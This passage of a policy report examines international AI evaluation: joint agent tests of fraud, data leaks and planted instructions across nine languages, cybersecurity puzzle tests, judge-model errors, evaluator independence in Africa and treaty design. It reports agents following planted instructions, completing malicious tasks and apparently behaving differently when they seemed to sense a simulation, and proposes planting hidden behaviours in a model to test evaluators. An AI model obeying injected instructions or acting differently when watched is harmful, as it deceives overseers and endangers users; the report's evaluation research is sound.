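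The report does not name the four models. The agents were Model A, a large closed model (its developer had not released the weights), and Model B, a smaller open-weight model. The judges were Model C, also large and closed, and Model D, a smaller open-weight model whose developer claimed support only for English.

The exercise relied on two measures:

Pass rate = tasks that people marked as a pass ÷ all tasks

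Discrepancy rate = tasks on which a person and a judge model disagreed ÷ all tasks that the person did not mark "NA"

The Kiswahili results show how the first one works. The Kenyan team reports that Model A passed 39.06% of 64 malicious fraud tasks (25 tasks) and 20.68% of 29 malicious data-leak tasks (six tasks), for a total of 31 passes out of 93. The other figures in this table were calculated the same way.

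| Situation (Kiswahili) | Tasks | Model A passed | Model B passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | 93 | 31 (33%) | 12 (13%) |
| Planted instruction | 38 | 30 (79%) | 12 (32%) |
| Vague or careless request | 25 | 18 (72%) | 7 (28%) |
| All tasks | 156 | 79 (51%) | 31 (20%) |

Model A refused only a third of the openly malicious requests, which is not visible in its overall rate of 51%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks, and with equal numbers of each kind, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of 61%. The French team concluded that a single overall rate is extremely hard to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each situation.

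Across the nine languages, Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% and Model B's from about 14% to 35%. Some results in the earlier chatbot exercise reached 99%. The drop suggests that safeguards built for conversation work less well once a model can act, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. A low pass rate doesn't always mean a model is dangerous, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

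Pass rates were slightly higher in English on average, though not for every model or kind of task. The Korean team compared answers to the same tasks in English and Korean. Of 112 that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean, while only nine of the 127 that failed in English passed in Korean. Both agents refused the fake Safaricom task in English but completed it in Telugu.

The agents resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspects that the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, including harmful ones, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. If that is right, a government could see a good safety score in its own language and wrongly conclude that the agents are safe.

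### What the cybersecurity strand showed about method

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. They gave two open models, labelled E and F, 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, both of which are public puzzle sets. The basic set-up allowed ten attempts at each puzzle. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see how much each change affected the score.

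The choice of puzzles affected the results far more than any setting did. Both models solved more than half of the Intercode puzzles on average but only about a tenth of the Cybench puzzles. A claim that a model "solved 60% of cyber tasks" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test.

Testing each puzzle only once would have been unreliable, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. The uncertainty in the average score shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a laboratory with a small budget might reasonably stop at five.

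The models solved almost no extra puzzles when the testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Model E often reached the limit because it kept repeating ideas that had already failed. Seah and colleagues warn that a stronger model might make better use of the extra tokens, so testers would need to check each new generation.

Faults in the test also lowered the scores. One Intercode puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of an environment fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved many of these puzzles another way, so the faults don't explain every failure, but someone who saw only the final score would have attributed all of them to the model.

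The report contradicts itself on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse at high temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but the list of key findings reverses the two. UK AISI repeats the reversed version in its summary. The charts and figures support the detailed analysis, so a laboratory that relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

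### Why the same model can get different scores

When two countries report different pass rates for the same model, the model may behave differently in their languages, or the countries may have run the test differently.

Translation is one possible cause. The Hindi team replaced Safaricom and its payment service, M-Pesa, with the Indian company Airtel and Airtel Money, which made the task more realistic but also slightly different. In another Hindi task, one agent failed because it translated people's names into English, while the simulated tool required an exact match in Hindi. The other agent kept the Hindi names and succeeded. Translators also had to decide which parts of the code to translate, and sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool.

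Unrealistic tools can cause errors and change how agents behave. A simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept a common way of searching by user, so searches that would have worked on the real site failed. Some agents seemed to notice they were in a simulation. One made up personal data for a fake identity and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the request was real.

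Two laboratories could follow a shared rule such as "use temperature 1.0" and still run the same model quite differently, because other settings change how much effect temperature has. Temperature had little effect on Model F, probably because its developer had set two further limits on unlikely words.

Scoring rules can produce even larger gaps. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 30% of its attempts. A laboratory that reports average success would score it at 30%. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success as a pass would score it at about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, if the attempts are independent. The average is a better guide to the model's reliability, while the ten-attempt score is more useful for judging what an attacker who can keep trying could do with it.

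Human markers disagree too. Singapore ran the English test once per model, so every team saw the same answers from Model A, but the model's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian team's chapter on Farsi, 60% in the French chapter and 59.5% in the Korean one. The gap is larger for the 25 vague or careless requests in English. Australia passed Model B on three of them (12%), while Japan passed what appears to be the same model on seven (28%). The report does not explain the difference. Markers disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

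Judge models also make errors. On average, Model C disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of tasks and Model D on about 28%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human markers. If an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human markers failed it, while a judge might pass it because the agent had not finished. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human markers.

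The overall pass rate can hide these errors completely. In Japan's figures for one agent in English, a judge passed 61 of 93 malicious tasks, while the human markers passed 46. On the 38 tasks with planted instructions, the judge passed 10 and the human markers passed 25. On the remaining 25 tasks, both passed 17. Both therefore passed 88 of the 156 tasks in total, even though they must have disagreed on at least 30.

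Even the discrepancy rates are hard to compare. The main chapter puts Model D's highest rate for any language at 41%, but the Mandarin chapter gives it 45% for fraud and 65% for data leaks, so its average in Mandarin must be at least 45%. The Australian team mentions "NA" results as one reason for its high figures, so it may have counted tasks that the common formula leaves out.

Finally, 156 tasks is a small sample. If they were a random selection of possible tasks, Model A's 51% in Kiswahili would have a margin of error from about 43% to 58%, before allowing for the problems above.

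The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the exercise's focus as improving methods, "not ranking models", so these weaknesses are less serious than they would be in a league table. The results are good evidence of what can go wrong in a joint test, but they don't reliably show how safe any product was.

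### The first common guidance

After the San Diego meeting, members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). They expanded the agreed practices into fuller guidance, which they completed in July 2026 when they met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The guidance is for outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses (the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026)), and following it is voluntary.

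The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) says that testers who compare models should always mark answers by the same rules, though they need not always ask the question in the same way. If the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best, testers should adapt the prompt to each model, because a fixed prompt may suit one and handicap another. This makes the comparison fairer but also more dependent on the testers' skill.

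The guidance recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups, so that testers don't tune a prompt until it happens to work on the test questions. Testers explore with two to five questions, refine their prompts on 70% to 80% of the set, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. These percentages are only a starting point, because in a small test they leave too few questions for the final score. If the institutes had split the 156 agent tasks this way, only 31 to 47 would have been left. A model that passed half of 40 tasks would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, so joint tests that follow this advice will need many more questions.

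Testers should also record the exact model version, the company that hosts it and whether its safeguards were on. Hosts sometimes compress a model to save money, or limit how much text it can read at once, and either change can affect its abilities. Under the guidance, testers should also keep full logs, check a sample of a judge model's verdicts against human ones, and look for cheating, such as an agent finding the answers online.

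The guidance lacks much of what a frontier AI treaty would need. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and has no dedicated advice on agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. Members have left other questions open, including whether a cheaper version of a test is acceptable, which steps a laboratory with little money should do first, and how to detect a model's awareness of being tested when its output doesn't mention it. Their next guidance will give particular attention to agents.

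### What evaluators should publish

A second laboratory can't repeat a test without knowing how the first one ran it, but some of those details are dangerous to share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), that evaluators be as open as possible by default. It says they should publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest.

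The institute wants almost every result to include a margin of error. In its example, a model scores 83 out of 100, with a margin from 74% to 89%. If a second model scored 87, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Evaluators should withhold hazardous questions about weapons or cyberattacks, but describe how they wrote and checked them. They should also withhold successful ways of breaking a model's safeguards, because criminals could use them, and many ordinary test questions, so that developers can't train models on them.

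The public would get enough to understand a result, governments and other trusted bodies could receive more under controls, and the developer might need full details of a weakness to fix it. The institute names the members of the Network as suitable recipients of the withheld material, which works among ten partners who mostly trust one another. A treaty that included China would have to decide whether membership alone made a government trusted. It would probably be safer to approve recipients for each type of hazard.

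The Network's own exercises don't fully meet the Canadian standard. The 2025 report on agents omits the names of the models tested, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests on the same models. Anonymity may have made it easier for institutes to discuss faults frankly, and it discouraged readers from treating the results as a ranking. The organisers of the second exercise, by contrast, published its questions online, so developers can now train on them.

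### What a treaty could add

A treaty could guarantee testers access to models. The published reports describe no joint test of a model before its release. An institute can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, but a company can change or withdraw a closed one before anyone repeats the test. Treaty members could agree to require their developers to provide models before release, preserve the tested version for a fixed period, and let approved testers switch off the safeguards. If the safeguards stay on, a test of dangerous abilities may only measure how often the model refuses.

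It could also create a duty to repeat important tests. If two institutes got different scores, they could look for the cause one step at a time:

1. The second institute marks the first one's saved answers. A gap at this stage comes from the markers.
2. It runs the first institute's code on its own copy of the model. A new gap points to the computing set-up or to chance.
3. It repeats the test with its own translation, prompts and tools. Any further gap shows how much the result depends on those choices.

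Testing agents this way would be slow if people marked every record. The fraud and data-leak strand ran 156 tasks with two agents in nine languages, which produced 2,808 records. At ten minutes each, marking them once would take 468 hours. A treaty could limit the duty to the most dangerous abilities and a random sample of records, with new private questions each time.

Members would also have to agree on how to use the results. Today a poor score in a joint exercise has no set consequence. Mutual recognition would not settle this, because it covers only the score. A fixed pass mark would be premature for tests like those of 2025. If the mark were 50%, Model A's Kiswahili score of 51% would pass, although its margin of error extends well below 50%. A more defensible first use would be to require the developer to explain a worrying score and a second institute to repeat the test.

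Attaching legal consequences to test results could make joint testing worse in some ways. The institutes have published their own mistakes, including faulty puzzles and disagreements between markers, at least partly because little depended on the scores. If a failed test could delay a product worth billions of dollars, governments might defend their own companies' models, and testers might become less willing to admit errors. A treaty could protect this openness by keeping exercises on testing methods separate from tests with legal consequences.

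Some improvements don't need a treaty. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues for strengthening the Network and linking its institutes to the UN's scientific panel, so that a wider group of countries helps decide what to measure. The members could also start repeating one another's tests now. Without a treaty, however, they could not compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, or stop a member from leaving when a result embarrassed one of its own developers.

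## Building evaluation capacity in lower-resource states

Kenya's AI safety institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the Network's 2025 exercise on AI agents, but Singapore's institute ran them. A government that contributes to an evaluation in this way may still lack the staff, computing power, model access, local test questions or long-term funding to run one alone.

The staff must also be free to report bad news. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if its evaluators use their own judgement about methods and results, and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. The paper adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

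### Why test models that other countries build

Most governments will never build a frontier model, but their citizens use these models, often in languages the developers barely tested. Leading speech-recognition systems have error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, according to a Gates Foundation report described in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). A Nigerian ministry that relied on the English figure to plan a telephone health line would greatly underestimate the errors Yoruba-speaking callers would face.

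Safeguards also vary between models. Adan and colleagues note that the two models tested in the Network's second exercise differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, a large gap for a government choosing between them. Vij and colleagues report that invented or meaningless text was more common in lower-resourced languages such as Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The developer of one of the models officially supported only English, so it could truthfully have said that its model was safe in every supported language without testing Kiswahili. A buyer in Nairobi therefore has reason to check how the model performs in Kiswahili.

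Evaluations should account for local uses as well as local languages. Researchers at Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. A model could do well on such a test and still give poor advice in a rural Kenyan clinic.

Not every state needs to run every test. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon should give nearly the same result in any country, so a small state would usually do better to rely on another institute's results, if it can trust them. Local testing is most justified where the results depend on the country.

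### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for African AI evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation to analyse. Ten tested models or benchmarks. The other two, including Qhala's critique, assessed existing evaluations or published evidence without running a model.

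The researchers looked at four dimensions of each project:

- **Power** is who decides what to test and how (design authority), and who controls the computing power, data, funds and model access (infrastructure authority).
- **Access** is the terms on which others supply those resources, such as how long they last and who may withdraw them.
- **Adequacy** is whether the test is rigorous enough and fits the setting it claims to describe.
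- **Independence** is whether the evaluators can choose their subject, run and repeat the test, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval.

Three researchers classified every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Combining the two kinds of power gave four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
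|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | mostly others | others | a Barcelona study of ultrasound scans from five African countries |
| Dependent innovation | the evaluator | others, or the project used none | AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | the evaluator | the evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study in Uganda |
| Execution without design | others | the evaluator runs the tests | the EU's AI Office in the Network's third exercise |

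Among the African projects, four were extractive, five dependent and three constrained but independent. The Barcelona study shows that the cost of hardware is not always the obstacle. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images. Researchers in Spain did all the design and analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics card, which the African hospitals could probably have afforded. The hospitals had no part in deciding how to test the system, and the project did not improve their ability to test others.

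AfroBench had African leadership, but its computing came from Google Cloud and OpenAI credits that expire. Computing for IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, came from five short-term sources. Adan and colleagues judged both projects to be partly independent, and found a high level of independence in only two others. Sunbird AI used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time, and South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, with their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer labour.

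Adan and colleagues' main finding is that taking part in an evaluation does not give a participant authority over it. Participants who controlled only the design were never more than partially independent. They acknowledge that the result is partly built into their definitions, which count a team as independent only if it can run and repeat a test.

How they classify funding also affects the result. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but a company's computing credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. This is reasonable if the concern is pressure from a developer. But grants and credits both run out, so Sunbird's position looks much weaker if the concern is whether the work will continue. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Lelapa AI in South Africa, which trained and tested its own small language model on free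 Microsoft credits, counts as having partial control of its resources, while AfroBench, which also ran on credits, counts as having none.

The sample is small and covers only projects with good public records. None of the five teams that measured models' capabilities documents having access to companies' models before release or to the internals of private systems, so any evidence they produce about such models comes after the decision to release them.

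### Ten institutes, and Kenya's part

To check whether the pattern in Africa simply reflects poverty, Adan and colleagues recorded what every Network member did in the three published joint exercises. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States took no part in the third exercise.

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
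|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. No record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is one of the world's richest countries, so national income can't fully explain this. Canada may have chosen to contribute language skills and leave the computing to others, which would be a sensible division of labour.

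Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff marked Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili chapter. In the third, they also designed the fraud tasks and translated the data. Kenya was one of four non-leading members that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design, and the only one of the four that did not run models.

Adan and colleagues then checked Kenya's position against the conditions they would like joint exercises to meet. Kenya partly met the condition on design, because it added tasks but did not lead a group of tests or decide how to score them. It had no model access or computing power of its own, and the public reports include no terms for keeping or renewing access. The exercise covered some Kenyan risks, though automated judgments differed from human ones unusually often in Kiswahili. Kenyan staff received co-author credit,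 but no document gives them a right to rerun the tests.

The researchers link judge models' accuracy to speakers' authority, since the models did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little control over the tools. The evidence is mixed. In the second exercise, the automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan helped lead that exercise and ran its own tests. The Mandarin chapter of the third exercise also gives very high disagreement rates. Judge models seem to make errors in many languages, including those of countries with well-resourced institutes.

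The study relies on documents, which may describe the lead institutes' work more fully than anyone else's, so "none recorded" doesn't prove that Kenya never ran a model. The records also don't show whether Kenya asked to run the tests and was refused, or preferred to spend its staff time on other things. The researchers plan interviews to find out. Until then, the study is good evidence of how the Network divided the work, but only weak evidence of why.

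### What institutes have to spend

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best funded, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years, roughly a twelfth of Britain's annual funding. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million for a new one in late 2025. Singapore placed its institute in a university research centre that had started in 2022 with S$50 million. South Korea planned for about 30 staff when it opened its institute in November 2024. The EU's AI Office reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them enforce the AI Act and do no testing. These official figures cover different years and duties, so they are only roughly comparable.

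Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computing power on the public record, according to Adan and colleagues. The national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 requires Sh152 billion, or roughly $1.2 billion, according to Njaaga (2026), *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. That figure covers estimated needs in health, farming, schools, public services and research, and does not show whether the money exists or how much of it would go to testing. The strategy calls for AI risk and safety mechanisms, according to the OECD's summary. Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain helped develop it, The Standard reports, so foreign donors were involved in Kenya's AI policy before any treaty existed.

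A dedicated institute isn't essential. Australia ran models in both of the 2025 exercises before it had one, because scientists at CSIRO, its national science agency, already knew how. A country with a strong statistics office, cybersecurity agency or university department could start there.

Computing for a modest evaluation also costs less than the budgets above suggest. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, Sunbird's 20 hours of processor time would have cost $60. Marking is a larger expense, because at ten minutes a record, one person would need 52 hours to mark one language in the Network's agent exercise.

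Tests of dangerous abilities cost more. At the basic settings of the Network's hacking test, a model could use up to about 3 billion tokens, which would cost $3,000 at $1 per million tokens and $30,000 at $10. Many lower-income governments could pay that once. Paying it for every new model is harder, and so is keeping engineers who can tell whether a low score came from the model or from a broken test.

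### Six kinds of help

| Help | What remains when the donor leaves |
|---|---|
| Training courses | people with new skills, if they stay in public service |
| Seconded staff | the methods that local staff have already used without supervision |
| Computing credits | data and published results, but no machines |
| Guaranteed model access | a legal right, if a treaty or national law creates it |
| A regional test centre | a building, machines and a team, along with their running costs |
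| Lasting core funds | a working institute, for as long as the payments continue |

Training is the easiest help to offer and to count, which may be why governments announce so much of it, but it does not create jobs for the people trained. An engineer who learns to test models and then returns to a ministry with no testing budget will probably look for work at a company or abroad. Donors could prevent some of these departures by training only people who already have a post and funding that post for a few years.

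Seconded staff teach skills that are hard to learn in a classroom, such as noticing that an agent failed because a file had the wrong name. But they may end up doing the work themselves. A British engineer who spends six months in Nairobi, for example, should spend the last two months watching Kenyan colleagues run a complete test on a new model.

**Computing credits** build the least lasting capacity. Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the programmes that the African projects used and found that none renews automatically, so researchers must reapply. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. Credits can also come from the developer whose models are being tested. Uhura, another African-led benchmark, tested OpenAI's models with free OpenAI credits, and several OpenAI employees co-authored it. That doesn't mean the results were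 wrong, but an outside evaluator would prefer not to depend on the company it is evaluating.

Guaranteed model access would cost donors almost nothing, because developers would bear the burden. But a right to test closed models would be of little use to a state without people to do the testing, so it has to come with money for staff.

**A regional test centre** spreads the cost of people and machines over several states. It might work best if states were grouped by language rather than geography, since Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could all use a Kiswahili test. But the host country would have easier access than its neighbours, and the centre could reproduce the division that Adan and colleagues found in the Network on a smaller scale. Local machines don't guarantee access either. Adan and colleagues list Cassava Technologies, an African data centre company, as having no documented programme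 for AI researchers.

**Long-term core funding** pays for costs that project grants usually leave out, such as salaries between projects. In a white paper, the Emirates Foundation, a philanthropy in the United Arab Emirates, identifies independent evaluation as a gap that philanthropy could fill, and notes that institutions take a decade to build while most grants last one to three years (Khaleej Times). A treaty could instead pay a fixed share of an institute's costs from assessed contributions. Alternatively, a single gift of $30 million could fund an endowment. At a 4% annual return after inflation, it would provide $1.2 million a year indefinitely, enough for a small team in a lower-income country.

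Core funds should probably come first, because the other five kinds of help all depend on having staff to receive them. They are also the hardest to get, because a minister can get publicity from opening a test centre or handing out certificates, but not from paying an engineer's salary year after year. Donors also reasonably worry that permanent funding removes their leverage over an institute that does poor work. Testing the institute's competence periodically would partly address that concern.

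### Chemical laboratories that must keep passing

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has run such tests since 1996. Its inspectors may need outside laboratories to confirm what is in a sample, and a wrong answer could lead to a false accusation against a state. The OPCW therefore sends samples only to laboratories that have earned its designation.

The OPCW organises a proficiency test twice a year. One experienced laboratory prepares samples containing small amounts of relevant chemicals, the participants have 15 days to identify them, and another laboratory evaluates their reports. A participant that reports a chemical that isn't there fails. To be eligible, a laboratory needs quality accreditation and at least two As and a B in three consecutive tests. It must keep taking part to stay on the list, and it can lose its place after a bad result.

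Laboratories in China, India, Pakistan and Singapore have qualified alongside those in Europe and North America, but as late as 2023 Africa had none and Latin America had hardly any. The same rules applied to everyone, but the instruments, pure reference chemicals and years of practice needed to pass were much easier to get in some countries. The OPCW has tried to close the gap by running courses and pairing newer laboratories with designated ones. In 2023 it also opened a training and research centre near The Hague, which cost about €34 million, funded mostly by voluntary contributions from more than 50 countries.

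A treaty body could set a similar test for AI evaluators. It could take an open-weight model, train it to misbehave in a few specific situations, and give each institute two weeks to find out what was wrong. The body would know the right answers, which it usually wouldn't with a real model. An institute that found the hidden behaviours, and didn't report any that were absent, would have shown its skill whatever its budget or nationality. Other members would have a better reason to accept its results.

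The record of the chemical tests suggests two additions. The treaty should pay for candidates to prepare, or the list will include only countries that were already capable. It should also change the planted behaviours every time and include some that appear only in languages other than English, because a British team might well miss a fault that occurs only in Hausa.

### Sharing the data from nuclear test monitoring

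The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so. Its preparatory commission in Vienna still runs a worldwide network of stations that detect earthquakes, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. The commission's members pay assessed contributions based on the UN scale.

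Every state that has signed the treaty may receive the raw data and the commission's analyses. The commission trains the staff of national data centres to use them, gives the centres free software, and has supplied computers to many that lacked them. Kenya hosts two of the monitoring stations, and the University of Nairobi houses its data centre. The commission reports what the instruments recorded, and the treaty leaves each state to judge for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

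This gives a poor state much of what Adan and colleagues found missing in AI. Its analysts have a continuing right to the global network's data and tools, although they don't own the network, and they can repeat an analysis without asking anyone. The data are also useful for studying earthquakes, so a national centre has work even if nobody tests a bomb for ten years. An AI institute could similarly keep its staff in practice by checking the chatbots and translation systems that its government buys.

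The comparison is weaker on secrecy, because a seismic recording reveals little that would help someone build a weapon, whereas full logs of a hacking test might teach a reader how to attack a network. An AI treaty could give every member the logs from tests of language, fraud and medical advice, and control access to the hazardous ones. Because access would depend on the hazard, poorer members would not automatically lose it.

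### What the UN and China have delivered

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. He described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026)). Kenya's strategy has an estimated cost of about $1.2 billion, so the fund would cover two and a half plans of that size, though it could go much further if it concentrated on evaluation.

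By late 2026 the fund was still a proposal, and no payments to any institute had been publicly reported. Speaking in Bridgetown in November, nine months after New Delhi, Guterres again asked for money to build AI capacity. The UN has also promoted a global network for AI capacity building. Fudan University in Shanghai announced that the network had been created in Geneva in July, according to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. The announcement gave no budget or results.

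China has made more specific promises. In September 2024 it presented an AI capacity-building plan at the UN that included ten training workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025, and it held the first in Shanghai the same month. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, help for 30 countries to use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, and AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and ASEAN (Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026)). If 130 countries shared the 5,000 places equally, each would get fewer than eight a year. None of the announced measures is specifically for evaluating models.

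The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, according to Mediafax's *China vrea să conducă lumea în era AI*. The founding agreement says that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres calling the body a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

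Five months later, the organisation's main public achievement was the agreement itself. The organisation may still prove important because, unlike the Network, it has a founding treaty, and it has many more members from poorer regions. It could finance evaluation institutes if its members wanted. It might also become a channel for selling Chinese technology, as Mediafax suggests. An institute that depended on Chinese funds and machines to test Chinese models would have the same problem as one that tested OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits.

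Western aid also favours using AI over checking it. In February 2026 a forum in Nairobi organised by Kenya, Italy and the UN Development Programme announced computing access for 130 African innovators working on climate, food and local-language voice technology (UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026)). This may well do a lot of good, but it helps people build systems, and some of those systems will need testing by someone with no stake in their success.

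### Access before frontier risk

Renata Dwan told Goldberg that Western governments and civil society groups at first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, while developing countries wanted to discuss capacity, access and inclusion. After the global recession and the pandemic, those countries saw AI as a way to recover lost ground.

Xi appealed to the same priorities in Shanghai. He warned that computing power and expertise were becoming concentrated in a few countries, and objected to security restrictions that keep technology from other countries (The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026)). Available figures support his warning about computing power. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, Black Engineer reports.

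One argument for putting access first is cost. A health ministry with too few nurses can reasonably ask why it should pay engineers to look for dangers that have not appeared, in models it did not build. Testing requirements can also delay a useful product or lead a company to skip a small market. The people most worried about frontier risk mostly live in countries that already have the technology.

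Criminals can use a frontier model to do serious harm to a poor country that never used it, for instance by attacking its hospitals or banks. The country probably has fewer people to repair the damage than a richer one. Its government can also waste money on technology that works badly. If it buys a speech system that misunderstands most Yoruba speakers, it has gained very little access to AI.

Letting recipients choose what to test would remove some of the disagreement. Kenya chose fraud and phishing, which are both a safety problem and an everyday threat to people who keep their money on their phones. A treaty could let each state spend its evaluation grant on what it considers most urgent, and separately give it the right to promptly receive the results when other members test models for weapons and hacking abilities. Donors who care mainly about catastrophic risk may object that this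 pays for ordinary consumer protection. They would get trained evaluators in more countries and a better chance that those countries join the treaty, but the new institutes might never work on catastrophic risks.

### Testing with very little money

Even with help, a new institute will have far more models than it can test. UK AISI summarises the advice that France's institute for AI evaluation has published for evaluators in this position. They should first work out which decision the test will inform, who will make it and what result would change the next step. They should then run a light test, go deeper only if it finds something, and state the limits of the work in their report.

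Suppose a Kenyan ministry is deciding whether to let a chatbot answer pregnant women's questions in Kiswahili, and will accept at most one dangerous answer in a hundred. Its evaluators write 50 realistic questions and ask a midwife to mark the answers. If ten are dangerous, the true rate is probably between 11% and 33%. Even 11% is far above the ministry's limit, so it can reject the chatbot after a few days' work, and a larger test would waste money.

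Finding no dangerous answers is less informative than finding some, so the advice to test in more depth only after finding a problem needs some care. If none of the 50 answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. When a test finds no failures, a rough upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of questions, so the evaluators would need about 300 safe answers in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. They would also have to tell the ministry that the result applies only to that version of the chatbot, in Kiswahili, for questions like the ones they asked.

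## Legal and political barriers to cooperation

Two institutes with enough money and staff for a joint test may still be legally barred from part of it. Export controls, sanctions, visa rules, secrecy laws and competition law all limit what people may tell each other across borders. Legislators wrote most of these rules to stop the spread of weapons, protect trade secrets or prevent price-fixing, and few mention AI safety.

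A treaty alone would not remove these barriers in the United States, because officials would usually also have to change a regulation, or Congress would have to change a statute. A formal treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty won less than half. The president can avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, but an executive agreement generally can't override an existing statute.

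### Export controls

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". It generally needs a licence from the Commerce Department if sending the same information to the colleague's home country would need one. The rule does not apply to colleagues with permanent residence or refugee status.

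Most academic AI research falls outside these controls because it is public or soon will be. The regulations don't cover published information or "fundamental research", meaning work that scientists intend to publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. Research still qualifies if a sponsor checks drafts for patentable ideas or a company's confidential data, but not if the sponsor can veto publication. Confidential material that a company lends to a project stays controlled even if the project's results are not.

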